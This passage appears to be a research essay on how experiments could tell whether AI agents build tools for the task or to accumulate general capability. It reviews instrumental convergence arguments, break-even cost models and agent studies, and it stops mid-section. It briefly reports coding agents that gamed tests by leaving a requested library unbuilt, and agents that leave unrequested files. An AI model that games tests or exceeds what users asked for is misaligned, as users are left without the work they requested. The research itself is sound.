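# How experiments could tell whether AI agents make tools for the task or to gain general capability

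## Why an agent might build a tool

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses each step of a job and other software carries it out. These agents often write scripts, functions and instruction files while they work, and some keep what they have written. AI safety researchers want to know why. According to an older argument in their field, the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals have reason to acquire the same general means, including better technology. A growing collection of tools could be an early sign of this, or it could just be a sensible way to do the task at hand.

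Suppose a user gives an agent a single file of customer addresses, with duplicate rows and dates in three formats, and asks for a clean copy. A dozen lines of throwaway code would be enough, but the agent writes a general file-cleaning program with options for other separators, date formats and languages. It tests the program, runs it on the address list and saves it in a folder of utilities. The user gets a clean file, and the saved program is now a tool, meaning anything an agent makes or acquires and can use again.

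### Four explanations

The agent may have built the program only because it helped to finish the current task, which is task-bound tool-making. Perhaps the file was messier than it looked, and a program with adjustable options was the quickest way to try different date formats. In that case, the program's generality is a by-product, and the agent just never deleted the saved copy.

The agent may also have expected more files like this one. In planned reuse, an agent builds a tool because it expects more tasks of a known kind, on which the tool will save enough work to justify building it. If the file's name ends in "week 1", for example, it is reasonable to write a program that also handles weeks 2 to 52.

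General capability accumulation is a broader motive. The agent builds or keeps tools because they expand what it can do later, whatever its tasks turn out to be. For example, it might keep a file-cleaning program without a particular second file in mind, because the program would be useful whether the agent later forecasts sales or catalogues birds.

Finally, an agent may write a program without weighing its benefits. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human code, much of it by programmers who value general, well-documented functions, and a model can pick up that style without learning when it helps. A building habit is tool-making that comes from learned patterns and does not depend on whether the tool is useful. An agent with this habit would write the same program even for a file that the user was about to delete.

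All four explanations fit the address list equally well. A comment at the top of the program reading "for use with future files" would not decide between them, because human programmers often write such comments and a model could reproduce one for any of these reasons. The motives can also mix. For example, an agent might write general code out of habit and then save it because it expects more files. The explanations differ only in what they predict the agent would have done in other circumstances, such as if it had known that no second file was coming or that the folder would be empty the next morning.

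### What instrumental convergence predicts

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007; published in conference proceedings in February 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently.

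Omohundro's standing example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, he reasoned that even this robot has a strong reason to make its algorithms more efficient or to learn faster, because such changes improve its performance for the whole of its future. More space, time, matter and energy also help with almost any goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement, describes the drives as instrumental subgoals that appear in a wide variety of systems. Omohundro had in mind systems that alter their own software or hardware. A script that an agent saves in a folder leaves its language model unchanged, so it is self-improvement only in a loose sense, but the reasoning about a lasting benefit still applies.

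The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) separates an agent's final goal, which is what it is ultimately trying to bring about, from the means it uses. The thesis holds that some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of these means is better technology, which Bostrom described, at its simplest, as "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs". The file-cleaning program fits that description because it turns dirty files into clean ones with less effort per file.

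The thesis is about what agents seek as a means to their goals, which limits what can count as evidence for it. Bostrom weighed the benefits of a technology against the costs of obtaining it, learning to use it and integrating it with what the agent already has. He listed reasons why even an all-powerful agent might leave a technology undeveloped, such as foreseeing no use for it or expecting its development to cost more than it was worth. He also wrote that there is no general reason to expect an agent to seek improvements to its mental abilities that are useless to it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

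The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will build tools where tools are useful. If an agent writes a general program when it knows that no second file is coming and that the folder will be empty tomorrow, its behavior looks more like a habit of building and does not confirm the thesis. Building a useful tool is only weak confirmation by itself, since an agent that makes a tool for one task or plans to reuse it is also choosing means to an end. The thesis goes further by predicting that agents with different goals will converge on the same general means.

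Even a large number of tools is weak evidence of an agent's motive if the agent gave up nothing to build them. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking them and acquiring resources for further checks, because each check makes it slightly more certain and it has no other goal to pursue. By the same reasoning, an agent that gives up nothing by building a tool needs only a tiny chance of a later benefit to justify it. An informative experiment therefore has to make the agent give up something to build.

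Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. His example was filing a tax return, which serves a great many human goals though nobody has a drive to do it. An experimenter should therefore test whether an agent's choices depend on how useful a tool would be, and need not show that the agent craves tools. Bostrom also thought that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, and he wrote mainly about a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. A weak agent may fail to build a tool because it doesn't see how the tool would help, so its failure is poor evidence against the thesis.

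### How agents make and keep tools

A language model alone only writes text. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, explains how tools extend it. To get today's weather, for example, the model writes the name of a weather function followed by a city in brackets. The surrounding software recognises this as a call, pauses the model, runs the function and puts the answer into the text, and the model continues from there. The survey uses "tool" only for functions like this, which run outside the model. Following a standard textbook definition, it counts a system as an agent if it perceives its surroundings and acts on them, so a model with only a calculator arguably does not qualify.

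An agent that can run code and save files can write new functions as well as call existing ones. Saving matters because a model can take into account only a limited stretch of text at one time, called its context window. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of reusable skills for agents, that what an agent has worked out about how to do a task is lost when the window closes. A coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times approaches the next one as if it were new, unless someone or something has stored the method.

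Two projects from 2023 showed what storing the method could do. In the first, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small programs. One part of the system proposed increasingly difficult tasks. GPT-4 wrote code for each task and revised it after errors, and a second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. The system stored successful programs in a skill library and retrieved the five most relevant ones for each new task. The researchers then emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a fresh world and gave it four new tasks, with three runs each. With the library, it succeeded in all twelve runs and needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without the library, it failed one of the twelve runs and needed an average of 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, another agent, solved none of the four tasks on its own but succeeded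 in four of twelve runs with Voyager's library.

The numbers are small, but they suggest that stored tools can help with tasks nobody had in mind when the model wrote them, a benefit that would make it worthwhile to accumulate tools for general use. They offer little evidence about why the model wrote the tools. The prompt for proposing tasks set the ultimate goal of discovering "as many diverse things as possible". The prompt for writing code instructed GPT-4 to make its functions "generic and reusable" because other functions would build on them. The software then saved every successful program automatically, so GPT-4 never had to decide whether to build or keep a tool.

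In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) aimed to cut costs. They gave GPT-4 three worked examples of a problem type, and it wrote a Python function to solve problems of that type. It then turned three more examples into tests, and a cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, used the finished function on new problems. One call to GPT-4 cost over 15 times as much as one to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the saving grew with every reuse. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 20.4% with step-by-step reasoning to 92.2% with the tool. Here too, the researchers had requested the tool, prompting GPT-4 to write "a generic Python function".

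Tools now often take the form of written skill files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and published it as an open standard in December 2025. A skill is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a short description and instructions. According to the standard's website, Agent Skills, the folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. At the start of a session, the agent reads only the names and descriptions. If a description seems to match the task, the agent opens the full instructions, then opens the other files when it needs them. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) estimates that each skill's name and description take up about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an agent can have many skills that it seldom opens.

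*How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) explains that some skills come from human experts and others from records of an agent's own work. Agents are often asked to write the second kind. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to save its successful approaches and common mistakes as a skill, and hopes that agents will eventually write, edit and evaluate skills on their own. One experiment in *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) prompts a model to turn records of past work into exactly one skill, general enough for similar tasks. An agent may therefore have many skills more because users and developers asked for them than because it was inclined to write them.

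### Why success and tool counts do not settle it

The simplest things to measure are whether the agent finished the task and how many tools it made. Success can't distinguish the four explanations in the address list example, because the user receives the same clean file under all of them. Success can even mislead, because if agents that build tools do better than agents that don't, their tools were useful, but an agent can also build a useful tool out of a habit that happens to suit the task.

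Counting tools also can't show why an agent built them, because accumulation, habit, and planned reuse across many different tasks would all produce a large number. One large task can call for twenty small scripts that the agent never needs again. Having more tools doesn't mean that an agent can do more, either. On a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues discuss, skills that people had prepared and checked raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the models generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite expert skills with no task to try them on and no judgment of the results. After thirty rounds, agents using the rewritten skills scored 15 points lower on average on the benchmark SkillsBench.

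### Ability and propensity

A more serious difficulty is that nearly all of the work on tool-making described so far instructs agents to make tools, so it tests ability (what a system can do) more than propensity (what it tends to do when it has a choice). *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and supplies test questions for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, but tool-making is not one of them.

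How well a model builds tools on request measures its ability. Cai and colleagues gave each model five attempts at a tool for each of six problem types. GPT-4 produced a valid tool in 25 of its 30 attempts and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 15. On the hard problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's main fault was writing functions so narrow that they might work only on the examples it had seen. An observer who hadn't seen the prompt might have concluded that the model was making tools only for the task at hand, when it had in fact tried to write general ones and failed.

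Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In the usual model of ability, the probability of success rises steadily with the system's level θ:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. For a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure, so they multiply two such curves:

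P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Success is now likely only while the tendency θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and A scales the peak to 1. In one of their examples, a system that likes red must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking would make it choose wrongly.

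Tool-making plausibly has the same shape. An agent can waste effort by never building a tool, even for fifty identical files, or by always building one, even for a single file. The limits depend on how much effort a tool takes and how often the agent will use it. An experiment on tools could borrow two features of the method. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used easy questions, so that a wrong answer would reflect a leaning and not a lack of skill. For tools, this means giving the agent two routes it can certainly manage, one with a tool and one without, and varying the effort involved. They also used prompts to push models towards one end of a scale or the other, and measured how far each model moved. If a prompt can shift a propensity, telling the agent to build a tool can easily hide what it would have done unprompted, so the main condition has to leave the choice open.

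### What an experimenter can change and record

These are the conditions an experimenter can change:

- The cost of building, compared with the cost of doing the task directly, determines the break-even point, the number of uses after which a tool has saved as much as it cost to build.
- The time horizon is how much further work the experimenter tells the agent to expect.
- Persistence is whether the things the agent builds survive into later tasks or the experimenter wipes them.
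- The agent's final goal can change while the available tools and their prices stay the same.
- The tools on offer can range from essential for the current task to no help with it at all.
- The instructions can order the agent to build, forbid it or leave the matter open.

And these are the results worth recording:

- Excess building is whatever the agent builds beyond what the least costly way of doing the announced tasks would include.
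- The timing of each tool shows whether the agent built it before or after the need for it appeared.
- Later use is whether the agent finds and runs the tool again when a suitable task arrives.

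## How much tool-making a task justifies

Whether an agent has built too much depends on how much tool-making its task justified. The basic calculation compares the effort of building a tool with the effort the tool saves each time the agent uses it.

### The break-even point

Suppose a job costs c₀ each time an agent does it directly and c₁ each time it uses a tool, and that building the tool costs C. All three could be amounts of money, time or tokens. Doing the job n times costs nc₀ without the tool and C + nc₁ with it, so the tool saves

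n(c₀ − c₁) − C

Building a tool breaks even when n equals C/(c₀ − c₁). An agent should build the tool if it expects more uses than that, and do the job directly if it expects fewer.

Some invented numbers for the address list show how much depends on n. Suppose cleaning one file takes 10,000 tokens with throwaway code and 2,000 with the general program, which takes 40,000 to write and test. The program breaks even at five files. For a single file, an agent that writes the program uses 42,000 tokens instead of 10,000. For 52 weekly files, it uses 144,000 instead of 520,000.

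Agents seldom know exactly what is coming, and tools can cost something to keep. If each of n expected tasks has a probability p of needing the tool, and keeping it costs k per task whether or not the agent uses it, the expected saving is

n[p(c₀ − c₁) − k] − C

If only one task in five involves a messy file, the program saves an average of 1,600 tokens per task. Keeping its name and description on the agent's list of skills uses about 100 of those, and the break-even point rises from 5 tasks to 27. If fewer than one task in 80 needs the program, listing it uses more tokens than it saves, so the agent never recovers the tokens spent writing it, however long it works.

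This calculation can justify building general tools. A program with many options takes more work to build but is more likely to be useful later. For an agent with thousands of varied tasks ahead and cheap storage, the most efficient plan could well include a large collection of general tools, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

Time matters as well. Wei, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Serve Now or Improve Later?*, studied systems that answer users' requests and build tools on the same processors, so that building competes with answering. In their model, requests arrive at a rate λ, the system uses the tool on a fraction a of them, and each use is worth u. Demand ends at time H and construction takes a time τ. If construction starts at time t, early enough to finish before H, the net value of the tool is

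λau(H − t − τ) − C

The net saving is positive only if construction starts before H − τ − C/(λau). For example, if demand lasts 100 minutes, construction takes 10 minutes and uses 30 units of resources, and the finished tool saves one unit per minute, the system has to start within the first 60 minutes. The fraction a can be low in practice. In one of the paper's tests, the system used written guidance for 27 of the 53 requests that had it ready on one serving engine, and for 38 of 89 on another.

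C should also include failed attempts. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, had coding agents write programs for a simulated two-armed robot. Five of the seven finished programs succeeded at the first draft and cost between $4.29 and $8.22 each to write. With the 13 failed campaigns included, the average was $55 per finished program. The researchers gave no break-even point because they never measured c₀, the cost of the robot's tasks without the programs. In *AgentEvolver* (2026), a system that revises its own tools during a task, Zhang, Yang and colleagues count construction, failed attempts and evaluation as costs of the task that prompted them. An experimenter should do the same, since a tool that is fast to use may have been expensive to obtain.

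### When a tool improves success

A tool that saves nothing can still be worthwhile if it helps the agent succeed more often. In *SkillMOO*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) had the language model GLM-5 attempt 16 software tasks with no skills, with a set of existing skills, and with a version of that set improved by an automated search. Working without skills cost the least on average for every task, since reading skills uses tokens. But the average pass rate was 39% with the improved skills, compared with 21% without skills and 14% with the original ones.

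The formula can include this benefit. If a success is worth v, and the tool raises the probability of success from q₀ to q₁, the gain per use is

c₀ − c₁ + v(q₁ − q₀)

On one task, repairing a broken software build, the improved skills raised the pass rate from 10% to 37% over no skills, and the cost per run from $1.06 to $1.10. The search that produced them cost $2.27. If a success is worth $1 to the user, the improved skills gain 23 cents per run and repay the search after ten runs, excluding the cost of writing the original skills. If a success is worth only 10 cents, they never repay it. An experimenter therefore has to set the value of success as well as the prices, or choose tasks that the agent is certain to complete either way.

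### Excess building

The formula measures excess building, which is any building beyond what the plan that uses the fewest tokens for the announced tasks would include. If the user announces one address list, that plan includes no general program, so all 40,000 tokens used to build one are excess. If the user announces 52 lists, the plan includes the program and none of those tokens are excess. An agent can also build less than the plan includes, for example by writing throwaway code 52 times.

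Tools can be more or less elaborate, and the same reasoning applies to each feature. A feature is worth adding if the effort it saves per use, multiplied by the number of uses, is more than the effort of adding it. For 52 lists of English addresses, the program is justified but its options for other languages are excess. Behavioural ecologists have studied a similar choice among foragers, who divide their time between making gear and using it. Ugan, Bright and Rogers modelled it in 2003, and Bettinger, Winterhalder and McElreath returned to it in 2006. By the same break-even reasoning, the longer a forager will use a net or spear, the more time it is worth spending to make it better.

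Excess building can come from a wish for general capability, from habit, or from a wrong guess about how many files the user has or how much the program will save, so it does not reveal a motive by itself. But an experimenter can track how the excess changes while varying the agent's circumstances, such as the number of tasks ahead.

### Measured break-even points

Few researchers have measured C, c₀ and c₁ for the same tool, and the results vary widely. Gong and colleagues divided the cost of their automated search by how much the improved skills saved per run over the originals. On the 12 tasks that GLM-5 could solve at all, the search paid for itself after between 5 and 682 uses, with a median of 45. The build-repair task took the fewest uses because the improved skills saved about 51 cents per run. The task that took the most had a search that cost $13.73 and saved about two cents per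 run. These figures are for improving existing skills, so they are of little use for estimating how many runs it takes to recover the cost of writing a skill from scratch.

In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tools that a model wrote from scratch. These were programs that check whether a web agent has completed its task, for example by confirming that the right person now owns a record. The alternative was to have a language model judge each result afresh. Writing a program cost a median of 1.7 cents with DeepSeek's Flash model and 7.7 cents with its Pro model. Counting only model fees, the median program broke even with the language-model judge after twelve assessments for Flash (range 2 to 29) and ten for Pro (range 2 to 36).

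The programs had an even larger advantage in speed. In a separate timing test with Flash, a program took a median of 0.58 seconds per check and a fresh judgment took 20.69 seconds. But the programs were less accurate. The researchers changed the starting data so that the same instruction required a different result, and scored accuracy by giving equal weight to accepting correct results and rejecting wrong ones. Programs written by Flash scored 93.2%, and fresh judgments by the same model scored 97.4%. For Pro the scores were 90.4% and 97.1%. One program had stored the status "Active" as the right answer when it should have looked up the current status. A user who cares about those errors would set the break-even point higher than one based on fees alone, or might never choose the program.

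How much tool-making a task justifies also depends on which resource the experimenter counts. Wei and colleagues calculated that one tool broke even after 2 uses when counted in tokens and 5 when counted in processor time. A second tool broke even after 3 uses in tokens but 80 in processor time, because building it occupied the graphics processor for about 4.3 seconds, while each model call it replaced took 0.05 seconds. In another test, choosing what to build based on token use took 74% fewer tokens but 86% more processor time than building nothing.

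Whether an agent has built too much can depend on which resource is measured, such as actions or processor time. An experimenter has to choose one resource, tell the agent which it is, and make the agent's result depend on how much of it the agent uses. An agent with a limited number of actions has a clear reason to use few of them, but it may have no reason to save processor time that somebody else pays for.

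### A game in which building is optional

*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) comes closer than these cost studies to testing an agent's own inclination to build tools. In the paper's game, an agent can succeed with or without a tool, and nobody tells it to make one.

The agent is in a vault with n locked doors and has to open all of them within a limited number of actions. Examining a door, combining two objects and using an object on a door each take one action, and picking things up doesn't count toward the limit. Whenever the agent examines a door, a part of one of T types falls out, along with a key to a random door, which may be a key the agent already has. One particular pair of part types combines into a machine, which the agent can use on any door to get that door's key. The opening instructions list the possible actions but don't mention a machine.

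The researchers gave the objects new names in every game so that a model could not rely on what it had read about other games. When they used invented words, Claude Opus made up a fantasy story around them, including a "rune-sphere" that did not exist in the game. When they used random strings of letters and digits, it lost track of its objects and won none of 40 games. It won 26 of 40 with single letters, so the researchers chose those. The new names reduce one kind of habitual building, in which a model makes a familiar object because it has seen the recipe before. A model can still infer from the word "combine" in the instructions that building is possible.

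To separate the ways in which an agent can fail, the researchers defined four probabilities:

- C, for curiosity, is the chance that the agent at some point holds both parts of the machine. (This C is unrelated to the cost of building.)
- R, for recognition, is the chance that it builds the machine, given that it holds the parts.
- E, for efficiency, is the chance that it wins, given that it has built the machine.
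- G, for "grind", is the chance that it wins without building the machine.

An agent wins either with the machine or without it, and it can only build the machine if it holds the parts. Its overall chance of success S is therefore exactly

S = CRE + G

S alone is a poor measure of building, as two hypothetical agents show. Both have C = 0.9 and E = 0.8. The first has R = 0.5 and G = 0.3, so it wins 66% of its games. The second has R = 0.2 and G = 0.6, so it wins about 74% even though it builds far less often.

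### When the machine pays

The researchers calculated when building is the better plan. Collecting all n keys by examining doors is a standard problem in probability, like completing a set of cards from random packets. It takes nHₙ examinations on average, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Using each key on its door takes another n actions, so the expected total by hand is

nHₙ + n

For 10 doors this is 29.3 + 10, or about 39 actions.

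Building has three stages. Finding all T part types takes T·H_T examinations on average, which is 8.3 for four types. Four types make six possible pairs, and finding the right one by trying them in random order takes 3.5 attempts on average. Finally, each door takes at most two actions, one to get its key with the machine and one to use the key, so 10 doors take at most 20. The expected total is at most 8.3 + 3.5 + 20, or about 32 actions.

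This is an upper limit because the agent finds some keys while looking for parts, and those doors need only one more action. Counting these keys brings the expected total down to about 26. Building is also safer. With 10 doors the agent has 47 actions, which gives it about an 81% chance of finding every key by hand. If it builds instead, it has about a 99% chance of finding the four part types in time, even if it needs all six attempts to find the right pair.

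The advantage of building disappears with fewer doors. With four part types, the researchers' upper limit for building is 25.8 actions for 7 doors, slightly more than the 25.1 needed by hand. For 8 doors it is 27.8, compared with 29.7 by hand. By this calculation, building is the better plan only when there are at least 8 doors, though the true threshold may be lower because of the keys found along the way.

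Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues ran the game only with 9, 10 or 11 doors and two to four part types, where building the machine is always worthwhile. Their experiment can therefore detect agents that build too little but not agents that build too much. To detect overbuilding as well, they could easily add a condition with three doors and four part types. Opening every door by hand would then take 8.5 actions on average, and just collecting the four part types would take 8.3. An agent that knew this and still tried to build the machine would be building more than the task justified.

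### Larger models often built less

Each model played 180 games. Larger models generally succeeded more often, but they did not build the machine more often. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) built it less often than the one with 4 billion. Larger models were generally better at gathering the parts and at winning once they had the machine, but they more often failed to recognize that they could build it, holding both parts and never putting them together. In a harder version with two building stages, Claude Sonnet and Opus were again much less likely than Haiku to take the first step.

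Tool-making does not simply decline as models get larger. Four other Qwen models, including the smallest Qwen3.5 model, built tools so rarely that the researchers left them out of the main charts. The comparison in this game therefore covers three Claude and three Qwen models.

A second experiment removed the gathering and building, leaving only the choice to look for a useful tool. The model received a long-division problem and between 4 and 20 tools with uninformative names. It could work out the answer itself or try the tools, one of which supposedly solved the problem. Every tool actually returned "no result". The researchers scored each run afterwards as if each tool in turn had been the useful one, and counted that tool as found if the model had called it before submitting an answer.

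| Qwen3.5 model size | Found the tool, no hint | Found the tool, told that one works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 4 billion | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 27 billion | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Without a hint, the larger the model, the less often it found the tool. But when told in the instructions that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, the largest model increased its average tool calls per problem from 0.2 to 5.6, and its rate of finding the tool rose from 0.02 to 0.60.

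### Did the capable models need the tool?

The obvious explanation is that the larger models didn't need help. Without the hint, the smallest Qwen3.5 model solved 35 of its 180 problems by hand, while the largest solved 157. A model that can do the division gains little by using its limited tokens on unexplained tools. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues explain the result in much the same way, but they also consider working by hand short-sighted because harder problems will eventually require a better method.

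This explanation fails for an older family of models. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet it found the tool at a rate of only 0.06, compared with 0.93 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The rate rose to 0.85 once the larger model was told that one tool worked, so it was able to search. The researchers suggest that some models are overconfident in their own arithmetic, but they did not test this by manipulating confidence. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which may have made it harder for them to notice that they were failing.

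In the vault game, the machine helped even capable models, but only an agent that knew the rules could have worked this out. The models had to use actions to combine parts without knowing whether this would produce anything, while examining doors produced keys from the start. Building too little could therefore be a reasonable response to uncertainty. An experimenter could check this by explaining the machine and its recipe in advance. The experiment would then test only whether the agent correctly compares the number of actions needed with and without the machine.

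These results count against a strong and indiscriminate drive to build. Models with such a drive should have built the machine whenever they had the parts, and the more capable models should have done so at least as often as the others. The results are much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because a machine built in one game was useless in the next and agents had no reason to accumulate anything. Models looked for a tool much more often once the hint gave them reason to think it would help, which fits part of the instrumental convergence thesis but fits task-bound tool-making equally well.

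### Files and tests that nobody requested

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that coding agents' changes to software can be bloated and hard to check. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, the agents' changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions.

However, the length of a change is a poor measure of how much of it is unneeded. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They split each final change into blocks, removed one block at a time, and counted a block as unneeded if the task's tests still passed without it. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. On average, 11% of the blocks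 of program code were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own changes.

That comparison depends on what the tests cover. By the tests alone, 33% of the developers' code blocks counted as unneeded, though the developers presumably had a purpose for most of them. The figure fell to 3% under a stronger check, which also compared the program's behaviour with the developer's version. Under this check, the agents' share of unneeded code was 4.5 percentage points higher than the developers'. An experiment on excess building has the same problem whenever it uses only a few tests to decide what a task required.

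The added tests are the closest thing here to unrequested tool-making, since anyone can run them again after a later change. They caught 68% of the small artificial bugs that Goel and colleagues inserted. But adding tests is standard practice among programmers, so a model could have learned it as a habit, and the finding is weak evidence about whether agents want more capability for themselves. The scripts that agents write for their own debugging would be better evidence, but these almost never remained in the final change, where debugging steps accounted for only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks.

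Results on longer tasks looked different. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 larger programming jobs, 58% of the extra edits were program code, and the models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code. Some of this code may have served functions that the benchmark's tests didn't check. Still, the pattern is a reason not to generalise from the vault game to all kinds of building.

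*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted unrequested files more directly, recording any new file that the task had not called for and that the agent had not removed by the end. When the task was to write code, agents left such files in at most 10.3% of runs with any combination of model and agent software. When the task was to run or test an existing function, the rate reached 79% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these files may have been justified, because the testing tasks allowed an agent to create a separate test program when it needed one.

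The software around the model made a large difference. On the same running and testing tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B left unrequested files in 78% of runs with the OpenHands framework but in only 5.5% with another framework, smolagents. A general drive in the model would not by itself explain this gap. Part of it may arise because the model failed to meet the task's objective more often with smolagents (66% of runs) than with OpenHands (31.5%). An agent that gives up early leaves few files behind, whether or not it is inclined to make extra ones.

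### Scripts that agents write twice

Coding agents also fail to build tools that would save them work. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, looked for scripts that an agent rewrote with only small changes. They compared scripts of at least five lines and counted two as near-duplicates if at least 60% of the distinct lines across the pair appeared in both. In Claude Code, such rewriting occurred in 21% of tasks and accounted for 1% of the cost. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler framework, it occurred in 51% to 68% of tasks, depending on the model, and accounted for 8% to 10% of the cost.

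Many of these scripts were short commands that the agent ran once without saving, often to inspect a value in the program. Others were saved files that the agent could have reused but rewrote. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent loses track of its files during a long task, and that rewriting a script can seem easier than finding and editing the old one. If an agent has to search for a script, read it and adapt it, this easily overlooked effort may bring c₁ close to c₀, and saving the script gains little.

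In a more extreme case, agents left out a tool that the user had explicitly requested. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that were asked for a library, a collection of code for other programs to use. Without access to the tests, the agents built only part of the requested library. When they had access, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. They did what was needed to pass the tests and neglected the reusable code, which is the opposite of accumulating general capability.

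An agent's built-in instructions can distort all these measurements. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Code's instructions include the sentence "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal." This probably helps explain why Claude Code seldom rewrote saved files, and it means that an agent may create few files because it is following its developer's instructions. Spelling out the limits in the user's request causes a similar problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents go beyond what users have authorised, warns that an agent can then follow the stated limits without having to infer them. To measure what an agent builds by choice, an experimenter also has to inspect the built-in instructions and keep them the same in every condition.

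## Changing how much work lies ahead

Whether the file-cleaning program is worth writing depends on how many more address lists the agent expects. An experimenter can keep the first task the same, change how much work the agent expects afterwards, and see whether it builds more. Psychologists have used this method for over a decade to study how people give up a reward now for information they can use later.

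### The Horizon Task

Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task in 2014. A participant plays many games, each with two slot machines that have different average payouts. Individual payouts vary around the average, so a single play reveals little about it. The experimenter picks the machine for the first four plays of each game. The participant then chooses freely, once in short games and six times in long ones.

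Suppose one machine has given an average of 50 points over three plays and the other has given 45 in its only play. With one choice left, the familiar machine is the better choice. With six left, trying the other machine will probably earn a few points fewer on that play, but if it is better, the participant can use it for the remaining five. The results seen so far are the same in both cases, so a consistent difference in the first free choice must come from the number of choices left. Later choices are less useful for this comparison because by then participants have seen different results.

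Comparing short and long games also controls for fixed preferences. Some people like unfamiliar options and others avoid them, so *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* uses the one-choice games as a baseline for each person. Similarly, an agent that builds tools out of habit would have a high baseline that does not rise when more work is coming.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, combined data from 1,392 people who had played the game in earlier studies. They began with the standard model of the first free choice, which gives the probability of choosing machine A over machine B:

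P(A) = σ((ΔR + αΔI + B)/η)

ΔR is machine A's average reward so far minus machine B's. ΔI is 1 if machine A is the less familiar one, −1 if machine B is, and 0 if the participant has seen both equally often. The information bonus α is the number of points the participant would give up to learn about the less familiar machine. The term B is a preference for the left or right side, and η is noise. The larger η is, the closer the choice comes to a coin toss. Both α and η were larger in long games, so participants sought out the less familiar machine more often and chose more randomly.

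Researchers usually interpret the extra noise as a second strategy, random exploration, in which people vary their choices to discover something better. However, what looks like noise could be a pattern too complicated for the standard model. Luo and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by fitting neural networks, which can capture much more complicated patterns. Even when given each participant's identity, the networks correctly predicted an average of 81.9% of first free choices in short games but only 75.9% in long ones. The gap was already present in each person's first game. The simplicity of the standard model therefore can't fully explain the gap. The researchers acknowledge, though, that unmeasured influences such as attention or boredom could still cause choices that look random.

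If an agent builds a tool in 10% of runs when no more work follows and in 25% when more does, it could be planning ahead or just choosing more randomly, since random choices push the rate towards 50%. An experimenter could check by adding a tool that saves more effort on the first task than it takes to build, and that the agent builds in perhaps 90% of runs when no more work follows. When more work follows, that rate should stay high if the agent is planning ahead and fall if it is choosing more randomly.

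### Language models and the number of choices left

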